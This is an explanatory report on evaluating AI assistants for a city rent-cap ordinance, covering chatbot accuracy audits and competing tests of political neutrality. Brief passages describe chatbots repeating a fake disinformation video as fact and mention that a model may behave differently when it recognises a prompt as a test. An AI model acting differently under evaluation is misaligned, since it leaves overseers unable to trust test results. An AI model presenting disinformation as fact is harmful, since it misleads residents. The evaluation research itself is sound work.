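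Checking only the final answer can miss problems in the reasoning. Among the human-labelled explanations in GRACE that contained at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right final answer. Pham and colleagues chose difficult explanations, so this isn't the rate for ordinary use. But the same problem could affect a tenant who asks whether the cap covers their building. The assistant might correctly say yes but give a reason that isn't in the ordinance, such as the number of floors. The tenant might then apply that reason to a friend's building and get the wrong answer.

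True sentences can also mislead in combination. Suppose the transcript records that a nearby town capped rents in 2022, that construction there fell by a third the next year, and that a planner said construction was falling across the whole region. A summary might include only the first two facts. The transcript supports both, but many readers will conclude that the cap caused the fall. The claim-by-claim procedure doesn't test that conclusion, because the summary never states it. The city could ask a few residents what they learned from the summary and check their answers against the documents. A model could list likely inferences with less effort, but somebody would have to find out whether real readers draw them.

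A summary can also repeat a bad source accurately. In October 2026 a fake video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. An answer that reported those claims as fact could match its source perfectly, so a checker would have to ask where the video came from to find the fault.

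### What audits of real answers have measured

Several organisations have compared chatbots' answers with outside evidence. Their headline rates look alike but measure different properties.

The largest comparison with journalism is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. It covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages. The raters were professional journalists at the participating broadcasters, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined which sites seven chatbots cited in answers about US elections, with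 results given in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

| Audit | Sample | Checked by | What counted as a failure | Rate | Property measured |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | More than 3,000 answers, four assistants | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | Any significant issue | 45% | A mixture |
| | | | Serious sourcing problem | 31% | Mainly quality of attribution |
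| | | | Major accuracy problem | 20% | Mainly accuracy |
| HalluHard, 2026 | Up to 1,500 claims per model in each of three subjects, plus 600 coding answers | Model judge with web search | Cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | 30% for the best model | Faithfulness to cited sources |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | More than 3,100 questions, four chatbots | Forum AI | Factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% | Accuracy |
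| | | | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in such an answer | 90% | A mixture |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | 168 answers, seven chatbots | NewsGuard analysts | Cites a partisan site posing as local news | 48.2% | Source quality |

An answer could count towards the EBU and BBC's 45% because of a missing attribution, an invented detail or outdated information, so the figure is not a rate of unfaithfulness. Outdated information, for example, can be faithful to an old article. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. The companion toolkit from BBC/EBU lists sourcing failures that include invented links, unverifiable claims and stories credited to the wrong outlet. A link to the wrong article is a failure of citation precision, like the misplaced citation in sentence 3 of the rent-cap summary, but the sentence it accompanies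 may still be true.

The study's strengths are that its raters were trained journalists and its sample covered many languages. However, the broadcasters have a stake in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers. BBC/EBU report that the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, but say that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The assistants of 2025 are also well behind current ones. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. No follow-up seems to have appeared, and in July 2026 the EBU's campaign for better AI governance still relied on the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

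HalluHard comes closest to measuring faithfulness, although the tested models chose their own sources. It has 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, each of which starts a three-turn conversation. Another model writes the follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60.0% of the checks without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%.

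Web search mostly fixed the references. On questions about research papers, the two kinds of failure changed like this:

| Model | Bad reference: no search | Bad reference: search | Unsupported content: no search | Unsupported content: search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited a real paper about a test called SimpleQA and said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says the reference answers should not change over time. A program that checks only whether the link works and the title matches would accept this citation. Fan and colleagues suggest that Claude did better with search because it cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers whose PDFs it couldn't open.

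Outside programming, failure rates also rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. If residents can ask the city's assistant follow-up questions, testing only its first answers could make it seem more reliable than it is.

HalluHard's rates won't apply to the city's assistant. The benchmark's questions are deliberately difficult and rely on obscure facts that a model has to find for itself, whereas the city's assistant is given its three documents. Newer models have also replaced the ones HalluHard tested. Its averages mix two units, because it counts failed claims in three subjects and failed answers in programming. The judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so an uncited claim doesn't affect the score, though it would lower citation recall.

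A failure rate can be much higher when it combines several criteria than when it counts only factual errors. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, but 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the company also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. A reader who judges answers by how their citations look may therefore trust inaccurate ones.

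Other audits measure accuracy by asking chatbots about claims already known to be false. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods 35% of the time in its regular test, double the rate a year earlier. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test, run with NewsGuard, in which chatbots failed less often than search engines, though the two were judged by different standards. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or didn't challenge a false premise. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page of results offered false information. Neither test compared the chatbots' answers with the sources they cited.

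In its September 2026 audit, NewsGuard examined who was behind the cited sites. Its prompts involved twelve partisan sites that present themselves as local news, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 81 cited at least one of these sites, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was one of these sites. An answer could count as a failure even if it summarised such a site's article accurately.

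The overall rate of 48.2% is more reliable than the ranking of chatbots. ChatGPT cited one of the sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but these rates are consistent with samples of only 24 answers each, with 17 citing a site for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. If so, Claude's 50% could reflect a true rate from about 31% to 69%. The prompts were also about the chosen sites, so the overall rate doesn't estimate how often chatbots cite such sites when asked ordinary questions about elections. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but Novaknown notes that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its source ratings inside chatbots.

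A smaller test a month later suggests that product design matters. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up sites of unknown origin targeting important US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

The city's staff choose the three documents, so they can judge the sources once, before the assistant summarises anything. If the city later lets the assistant search the web, somebody will have to decide which publishers it may use, or require it to say who owns each site it cites. Comparing the summary with the article wouldn't show that a campaign group had paid for the article.

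## What counts as a neutral answer, and how is neutrality measured?

A summary can favour tenants or landlords even when the city's documents support every claim in it. To test for this, the city first has to define a neutral summary, but some researchers argue that no text is neutral from every standpoint.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that political opinion has no neutral midpoint, because a moderate view is also a political position. If the assistant calls a looser cap a reasonable compromise, it disagrees with both the residents who want a strict cap and those who want none. Silence isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people rank below other values.

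Neutrality is also hard to verify. Nobody can trace all of an answer's effects on a vote or be sure of the intentions behind the answer. Because models choose tokens partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still write a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues answer their own argument with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or disclose its own slant. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish its known biases. A society can have many models with different leanings. Each approach has a drawback. A refusal might keep a tenant from learning their rights, and a long list of views can make the useful ones hard to find. Mirroring would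 give landlords and tenants different accounts of the same ordinance, which seems wrong for a city's only official assistant.

The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing if neutrality means being neutral from every standpoint. It is much weaker against a narrower claim, such as "residents on both sides get equally good help with letters to the council". A test can confirm or refute that claim, but someone still has to justify using equal help as the standard.

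### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

Whether the city should cap rents depends partly on how a person weighs tenants' security against owners' control of their property. No document can settle that, so a neutral answer presumably includes both sides. How much rents rose last year is a question of fact, and the housing report gives the figure as 4%. If one speaker at the hearing claimed that rents had fallen, giving that claim equal space and authority would mislead residents. Presenting a poorly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one is called false balance.

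Many questions mix facts and values. Whether a cap would reduce construction is a factual question, though the evidence may be uncertain. How much a given reduction matters is a question of values. The assistant could report how strong the evidence is and then give each side's reasons.

Equal space can also be the wrong standard when nobody disputes the facts. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) use a definition adapted from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which a neutral text presents all significant views in fair proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones or stating seriously contested claims as fact. If 30 tenants and 10 landlords spoke at the hearing, a summary in proportion to the speakers would give the tenants three quarters of the space, while an equal split would give them half. The faulty summary at the start, with its single clause for the landlords,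 is much closer to the proportional split than to the equal one.

A model can also err by treating a settled question as open. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now obsolete, responded to 68.8% of them with a range of views. Calling this an error assumes that those rights are settled, which is a judgement about values.

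### Political questionnaires

Many early tests gave models a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. A neutral model would presumably score zero on both, but nobody seems to have shown that a score of zero is neutral.

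The Political Compass Test has no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had instructed models to pick one of the test's four answers. Without that instruction, even the most compliant of their ten models gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time, and several never gave one. Of the 100 invalid responses they read, 63 argued both sides of the proposition. Many people would call these responses neutral, but the test can't score them.

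Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion on each proposition instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. Answers changed again when the models could write freely.

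These models are obsolete, but newer work still finds problems with the format. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. Such a model might agree that rents should be capped, then agree that they should not be. According to *GYROval* (2026), forced choice systematically changes models' answers, but researchers disagree about whether it makes their leanings look weaker or stronger.

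Multiple-choice tests are poor predictors of slant in open answers, partly because they record only a model's final position. An open answer can also be slanted through its choice of facts, their order and its wording. Whether a model ticks "agree" on rent caps or ticks nothing, it might write either a fair or a slanted summary of a hearing on them.

Artificial open-ended prompts can also distort estimates of a model's political leaning. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a template, such as "What is your opinion on X?", with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. The two kinds gave different estimates for the same model, topic and user stance. The difference was clearest for users with no stated stance, where the templates exaggerated the model's leaning in the direction of the inserted words.

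Human annotators ranked the templated prompts as less realistic than the other two kinds, and the gap was wider in the model annotators' rankings. A model might behave differently if it recognises a prompt as a test, though Chalkidis didn't examine whether recognition changed the answers. The city could avoid some of these problems by testing with questions its residents have asked.

### Matched requests from opposing sides

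Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine types of task. Each pair addresses the same topic from opposing political perspectives. In the city's version, one resident might ask for a letter urging the council to pass the cap and another for a letter urging it to reject the cap.

A model judge rates the answers on even-handedness, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused to help. For even-handedness, it compares the answers' depth, engagement and evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Comparing the letters doesn't reveal errors they share, so two equally persuasive letters that both misstate the ordinance would pass.

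On even-handedness, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of a subsample and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. But judges could agree and still be wrong, and these figures don't measure how often a judge misses a pair that careful readers would call uneven.

The 92% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because most pairs passed. The six models tested scored about 90% on average, so chance alone would produce about 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). After correcting for chance, κ is only about 0.56.

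The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the judges interpreted the same rubric differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably clearer and more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's reading seems closer to the rubric, which asks for similar depth and evidence. The city could prevent this disagreement by stating in its own rubric that a vague non-answer counts as a failure.

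The test covers mainly US politics and only single replies to short prompts. It also weights every topic equally, so an imbalance on a subject residents ask about every day counts the same as one on a subject they never raise.

### Five kinds of bias in a single answer

Paired prompts need two answers, but OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five axes:

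| Axis | What counts as bias | Rent-cap example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view | Putting a landlord's "property rights" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's slant | Answering a complaint about rent by calling landlords parasites |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the cap is a good idea" |
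| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist | Explaining only how a cap might discourage repairs |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a valid reason | Refusing to discuss the ordinance |

The coverage axis doesn't apply when the user asks for one side's case. If a resident asks for the arguments against the cap, an answer that gives only those arguments isn't penalized on that axis.

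OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity and used them to check the judge while revising the judge's instructions. Even these answers didn't score zero under the final rubric. OpenAI doesn't report how often the judge agrees with outside readers, and the standard comes from the company's own rules for how its models should behave. A low score therefore means that an answer fits OpenAI's idea of objectivity, and users who disagree with OpenAI about which viewpoints are "legitimate" may not accept the result.

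### Slant as readers perceive it

Another approach is to ask readers how slanted an answer is. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the answers. By this measure, an answer is neutral if readers don't see it as leaning either way.

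One question was whether the country should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or possible deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. For 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, although Republicans perceived a stronger one.

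The result is stronger because Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant. People with strong views tend to see even neutral coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. That effect could explain why Republicans saw the slant, but not why Democrats did.

Readers rated answers as less biased and higher in quality when the researchers had instructed the models to be neutral. But Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer may seem slanted and a factually wrong one neutral. Cautious wording can also favour the status quo. If the assistant said only that rents "may have changed", readers on both sides might call the answer neutral, even though the housing report gives a figure.

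### Expert editorial rules

Forum AI, which ran the audit of election answers described earlier, bases its definition of neutrality on professional editorial standards. Its benchmark, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), treats neutrality as a property of the prompt and the answer together. The procedure first classifies the prompt, for example as a factual question, a request to argue one side, a question with a loaded premise or a question about what should happen. The answer then passes or fails under the rules for that type of prompt.

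Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) explain several of these rules in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. If a user asks for one side's case, writing it faithfully is neutral and refusing is a failure. An answer should correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and should be balanced on questions about what should be done. The test also penalises false balance, which means treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equivalent.

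To write the rules, the company interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judged actual AI answers. Other specialists then applied draft rules to examples, and the company revised the rules where they disagreed. Once the labelling procedure was final, the company kept the rules fixed and allowed changes only to the judge's instructions. It compared the judge's verdicts with expert labels, used an AI coding agent to suggest changes where agreement was low, and repeated the process. The gold set had about 300 prompts with answers.

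For the final test, experts labelled about 160 new examples, and a senior expert settled any disagreements. Before that, the experts' agreement was 0.72 (plausible range 0.60 to 0.83) on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ, which exceeded the target of 0.67. The judge's F1 against the settled labels was 0.86, above the target of 0.70.

This is stronger validation than agreement between models. It shows that the judge can apply Forum AI's rules, but not whether those rules are right. Outsiders can't fully examine the rules because the complete flowcharts are proprietary. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that another equally qualified expert panel might have chosen different labels, and that giving each case a single label hides some real disagreement.

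Giving model judges a written definition of neutrality doesn't seem to be enough to make them agree. Vlahos and colleagues had four models use the same definition to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the model Grok. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9% neutral. In a smaller test, removing the definition left about 86% of the ratings unchanged, so the ratings seem to have depended mostly on each model's existing standard for neutrality. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell which model's ratings were closest to those of careful readers.

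### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on research into mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to let people who disagree trust the same source. They therefore define a neutral answer by how much each side approves of it. The sides are people with opposing positions on the issue, whatever their party, so a landlord who favours a rent cap would count among its supporters.

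Write *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) for the two sides' approval of an answer *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. In symbols, with *Y* for the set of possible answers, the frontier *P* is

$$P = \{\,y \in Y : \text{no } y' \in Y \text{ has } s_1(y') \ge s_1(y),\ s_2(y') \ge s_2(y), \text{ with at least one strict}\,\}$$

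The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \lvert s_1(y) - s_2(y) \rvert$$

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. Suppose supporters and opponents of the rent cap rate four answers:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
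| B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| D | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | Yes |

C is perfectly balanced, but both sides prefer B, so C is not on the frontier. Of the remaining three, B has by far the smallest gap and is the neutral choice. Without the frontier requirement, C would have been the neutral choice, and an assistant could get a perfect score by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

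The result depends on which answers the city tests. If nobody had written B, no other answer would have been at least as good as C for both sides, so C would have been on the frontier and its gap of zero would have made it the neutral choice. In theory, a continuous frontier crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point if each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, but the method can only find the best of the answers tested.

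To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO from 20 divisive US policy issues, with ten prompts on each. Almost all the prompts were adapted from Reddit posts, and they ranged from strongly for the policy, through neutral, to strongly against it. Five models gave their ordinary answers to each prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended without taking a position. This made eight answers to each of 200 prompts, or 1,600 in all.

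The study had 7,434 participants. Each gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The average results were:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues where it was the neutral choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
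| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ordinary answers from five models | 0.59–0.64 | 0.61–0.72 | 8 in total |

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On average, approval was only about 0.06 lower for a balanced answer than for one that took the reader's own side. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, the loss was 2% or less, so many people seem able to recognise a fair answer even if they would have preferred a partisan one. The drop in approval was much larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. Answers to politically charged prompts also got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, which suggests neutral test questions may make an assistant look better than it is.

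Only 4% of the balanced answers got a very low average rating. Some participants who gave very low ratings complained of false balance, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

The study is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer. It is weak evidence about any single answer, because only about 19 participants, divided between two sides, rated each one. The results for one kind of answer on one issue come from about 93 people per side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so small gaps between the sides on particular issues may be due to chance. To measure a gap to within ±0.05, the city would need roughly 280 people on each side.

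Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push the neutral answer towards the truth, but they leave this for future work. The city shouldn't rely on this effect, because supporters of the cap might welcome the false claim that rents rose 14%, and opponents might not know the figure is wrong.

Another objection is that giving unequal groups equal weight can preserve an imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval often protects the weaker group, because it gives a minority as much weight as a majority. This may not apply to a rent cap, where landlords may be fewer and more powerful. They argue more convincingly that people often dispute which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side could drive the other away from a shared source.

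### The same answer under different tests

Suppose a resident asks for an essay in favour of the cap. The assistant could refuse, write about both sides, or write the one-sided essay. A forced-choice questionnaire can't score any of these. Applying the other definitions gives roughly these results:

| Test | Refusal | Two-sided answer | One-sided essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Counts against the assistant | Passes if the opposing request gets equally good treatment | Passes if the opposing essay is as good |
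| Five axes | Fails without a valid reason | Passes on coverage | Exempt from the coverage axis |
| Perceived slant | May pass | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| NewsBench | Fails | Probably fails, because the resident asked for one side | Passes |
| Maximum equal approval | Balanced, but probably unpopular with both sides | Probably the neutral choice | Fails, because approval is lopsided |

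NewsBench and maximum equal approval produce opposite results for the last two answers. The difference might shrink if raters considered the resident's request, since the prompts in PARETO were mostly questions rather than requests for essays. If the resident had instead asked whether the city should cap rents, a good two-sided answer would probably pass all five tests, and the one-sided essay would fail most of them.

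The city can use different tests for different features. Paired prompts suit a tool that drafts letters to the council, because residents on each side want a persuasive letter. For summaries of the hearing, the city could check several versions against the transcript, discard any with errors, and ask supporters and opponents of the cap to rate the rest. Without the transcript check, an inaccurate summary could get the highest ratings.

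## Why do neutrality tests reach different verdicts?

Models from the same company can do well on one neutrality test and badly on another. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on the company's test of matched requests from opposing sides. In June, The Washington Post asked six models political questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

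Grok's results seem to conflict. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 more often gave only left-leaning arguments than only right-leaning ones. In October the design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, made models choose candidates in the US midterm elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans.

Anthropic also published new scores in October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, includes them.

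| Test, all in 2026 | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Matched requests from opposing sides | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% even-handed |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% even-handed |
| Anthropic, October | Matched requests from opposing sides | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% even-handed |
| Washington Post, June | Short answers to political questions | GPT-5.5 | 80% only left-leaning |
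| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% only left-leaning |
| | | Gab's Arya | 50% only left-leaning |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% only left-leaning, 57% both sides |
| | | Grok 4.3 | 40% only left-leaning |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% only left-leaning, 93% both sides |
| Convovo, October | Name one candidate | GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% of two-party picks were Democrats |
| | | Grok 4.7 | 92% of two-party picks were Republicans |

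No model version appears in more than one of these tests, so some of the differences in results may reflect real differences between versions. The rise from 95% to 99% is also hard to interpret because The Stochastic Parrot found no number of pairs, judge or margin of error for the October scores on the Anthropic pages it checked. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and two outside judges rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the uncertainty ranges went as low as 82%, so this test couldn't distinguish a 95% model from a 99% one.

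### The task

Claude's two results are compatible because Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally well when each asks, while the Post looked at which arguments a model offers in reply to a political question. A model could write equally good letters for and against a rent cap, then mention only the tenants' arguments when a resident asks whether rent caps are a good idea.

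The Post's categories also depend on a view of what balance requires. Asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini 3.1 Pro offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's method rewards this answer for covering both sides, but a test that penalises false balance might mark it down. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. That objection is fair for some of the questions, but it is much weaker for taxes on the wealthy, which GPT-5.5 supported raising, because that dispute is largely about values.

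### The length of the answer

The Post limited answers to 30 words, which is enough for perhaps two short arguments. A model that would cover both sides in 300 words might make only its first point under that limit.

The limit probably doesn't explain the whole result. Gemini had the same limit and still gave both sides in 93% of its answers. If the limit had cut arguments at random, left-only and right-only answers should have been about equally common. But GPT-5.5 gave only one right-only answer, and Arya, which its maker describes as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

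The city should test its assistant on answers of the length residents will read. If the website shows a two-sentence summary, a test of full-page answers could miss a slant that appears only when the assistant has to leave things out.

### Forced choice

Convovo asked each model whom to vote for in a particular race, and told it to name one candidate and not to hedge. Each model could search the web and answered three times for each of 479 congressional and governors' races, giving 1,437 answers in total.

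The headline percentages leave out refusals and picks from outside the two main parties. 林 gives the counts:

| Model | Picks for its favoured party | All two-party picks | Refusals | Favoured party's share of two-party picks | Favoured party's share of all answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 1,111 | 313 | 97% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 952 | 1,038 | 375 | 92% | 66% |

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply naming the likely winner.

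But a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous result. A model that slightly prefers one party's candidates in every race would pick that party every time, just as a model with a strong preference would. The 97% therefore shows that GPT's lean was consistent, but not how strong it was or whether it would affect a summary of a hearing.

Searching the web also changed the results, at least for Grok. Parikh later ran 30 races with search turned off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined the other five. Grok picked the Democrat in three and declined the other 27. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. The evidence for GPT is fairly good, but three picks are too few to show what Grok would prefer without search, because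 its refusals may have hidden a lean. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read, so hidden instructions may have contributed too.

### The language of the prompt

A model may also lean differently in different languages. Chalmers University of Technology analysed roughly 148,000 Swedish texts, but texts in one language can't show how much the language itself matters. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with the same requests in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, healthcare and public transport.

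For each combination of model, language and topic, which the study calls a cell, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to neutral requests. One English prompt asked for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and "supporting environmental policies". The neutral version replaced "supporting" with a word such as "concerning". The study covered 2,464 cells and about 74,000 passages.

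An embedding model then turned each passage into a list of numbers *x*. From the 20 one-sided passages in a cell, a simple classifier learned a list of weights *β* that separates the two sides. It scored each of the cell's neutral passages with

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-x\cdot\beta}} - 1$$

A passage's score is based on the classifier's estimated probability that it argues in favour. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.8 gives 0.6. The cell's neutral point is the average score of its ten neutral passages. Amayuelas and colleagues did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

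Suppose a model's neutral passages about rent caps score near 0 in English and well above 0 in Spanish. The Spanish passages would be closer to the model's own case for a cap. The gap would show that the model's neutral point differs between languages, but not which version readers would find fairer, because the model wrote the passages that define the two ends of the scale.

To find out what moves the neutral point, the study divided the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, among its possible sources. The systematic part is the variation between cells:

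| Source of variation | Share of total variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language, alone and combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone and in all combinations | 1.4% | 12% |
| Different prompts within a cell | 88.0% | – |

Language accounted for about five times as much variance as the choice of model. On every topic, the neutral points were more spread out across languages than across models. The pattern across languages was similar from model to model, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern with a mean correlation of 0.61. A city that finds its assistant leaning differently in Spanish may therefore not solve the problem by switching to another company's model.

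Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic. Chinese and Portuguese were far apart on public transport, for example, but on most other topics the gap narrowed or reversed. No single correction would make a model's Spanish answers match its English ones, so the city would have to test Spanish answers about rents specifically.

Some of the apparent language effect may come from translation, because the study used only one translation into each language of the short phrases that made up its prompts. To see how much word choice could matter, Amayuelas and colleagues compared synonyms within a language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units after a correction for sampling noise, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. A different translation would therefore have to change the results much more than a synonym does to explain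 the whole language effect.

The scores agree only moderately with human ratings. Three people rated passages in four of the languages. The correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.34 for individual passages, compared with 0.64 between two English-speaking raters. For topic averages, the correlation with each set of ratings was 0.51 to 0.77. This supports using the method to compare broad patterns, but not to judge a single passage. Ten neutral passages were also too few to give a reliable result for a single cell.

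### The wording of the prompt

Most of the variance, 88%, came from differences between the ten prompts given to the same model in the same language on the same topic. These prompts asked for different kinds of text, emphasised different aspects of the topic or used different neutral words.

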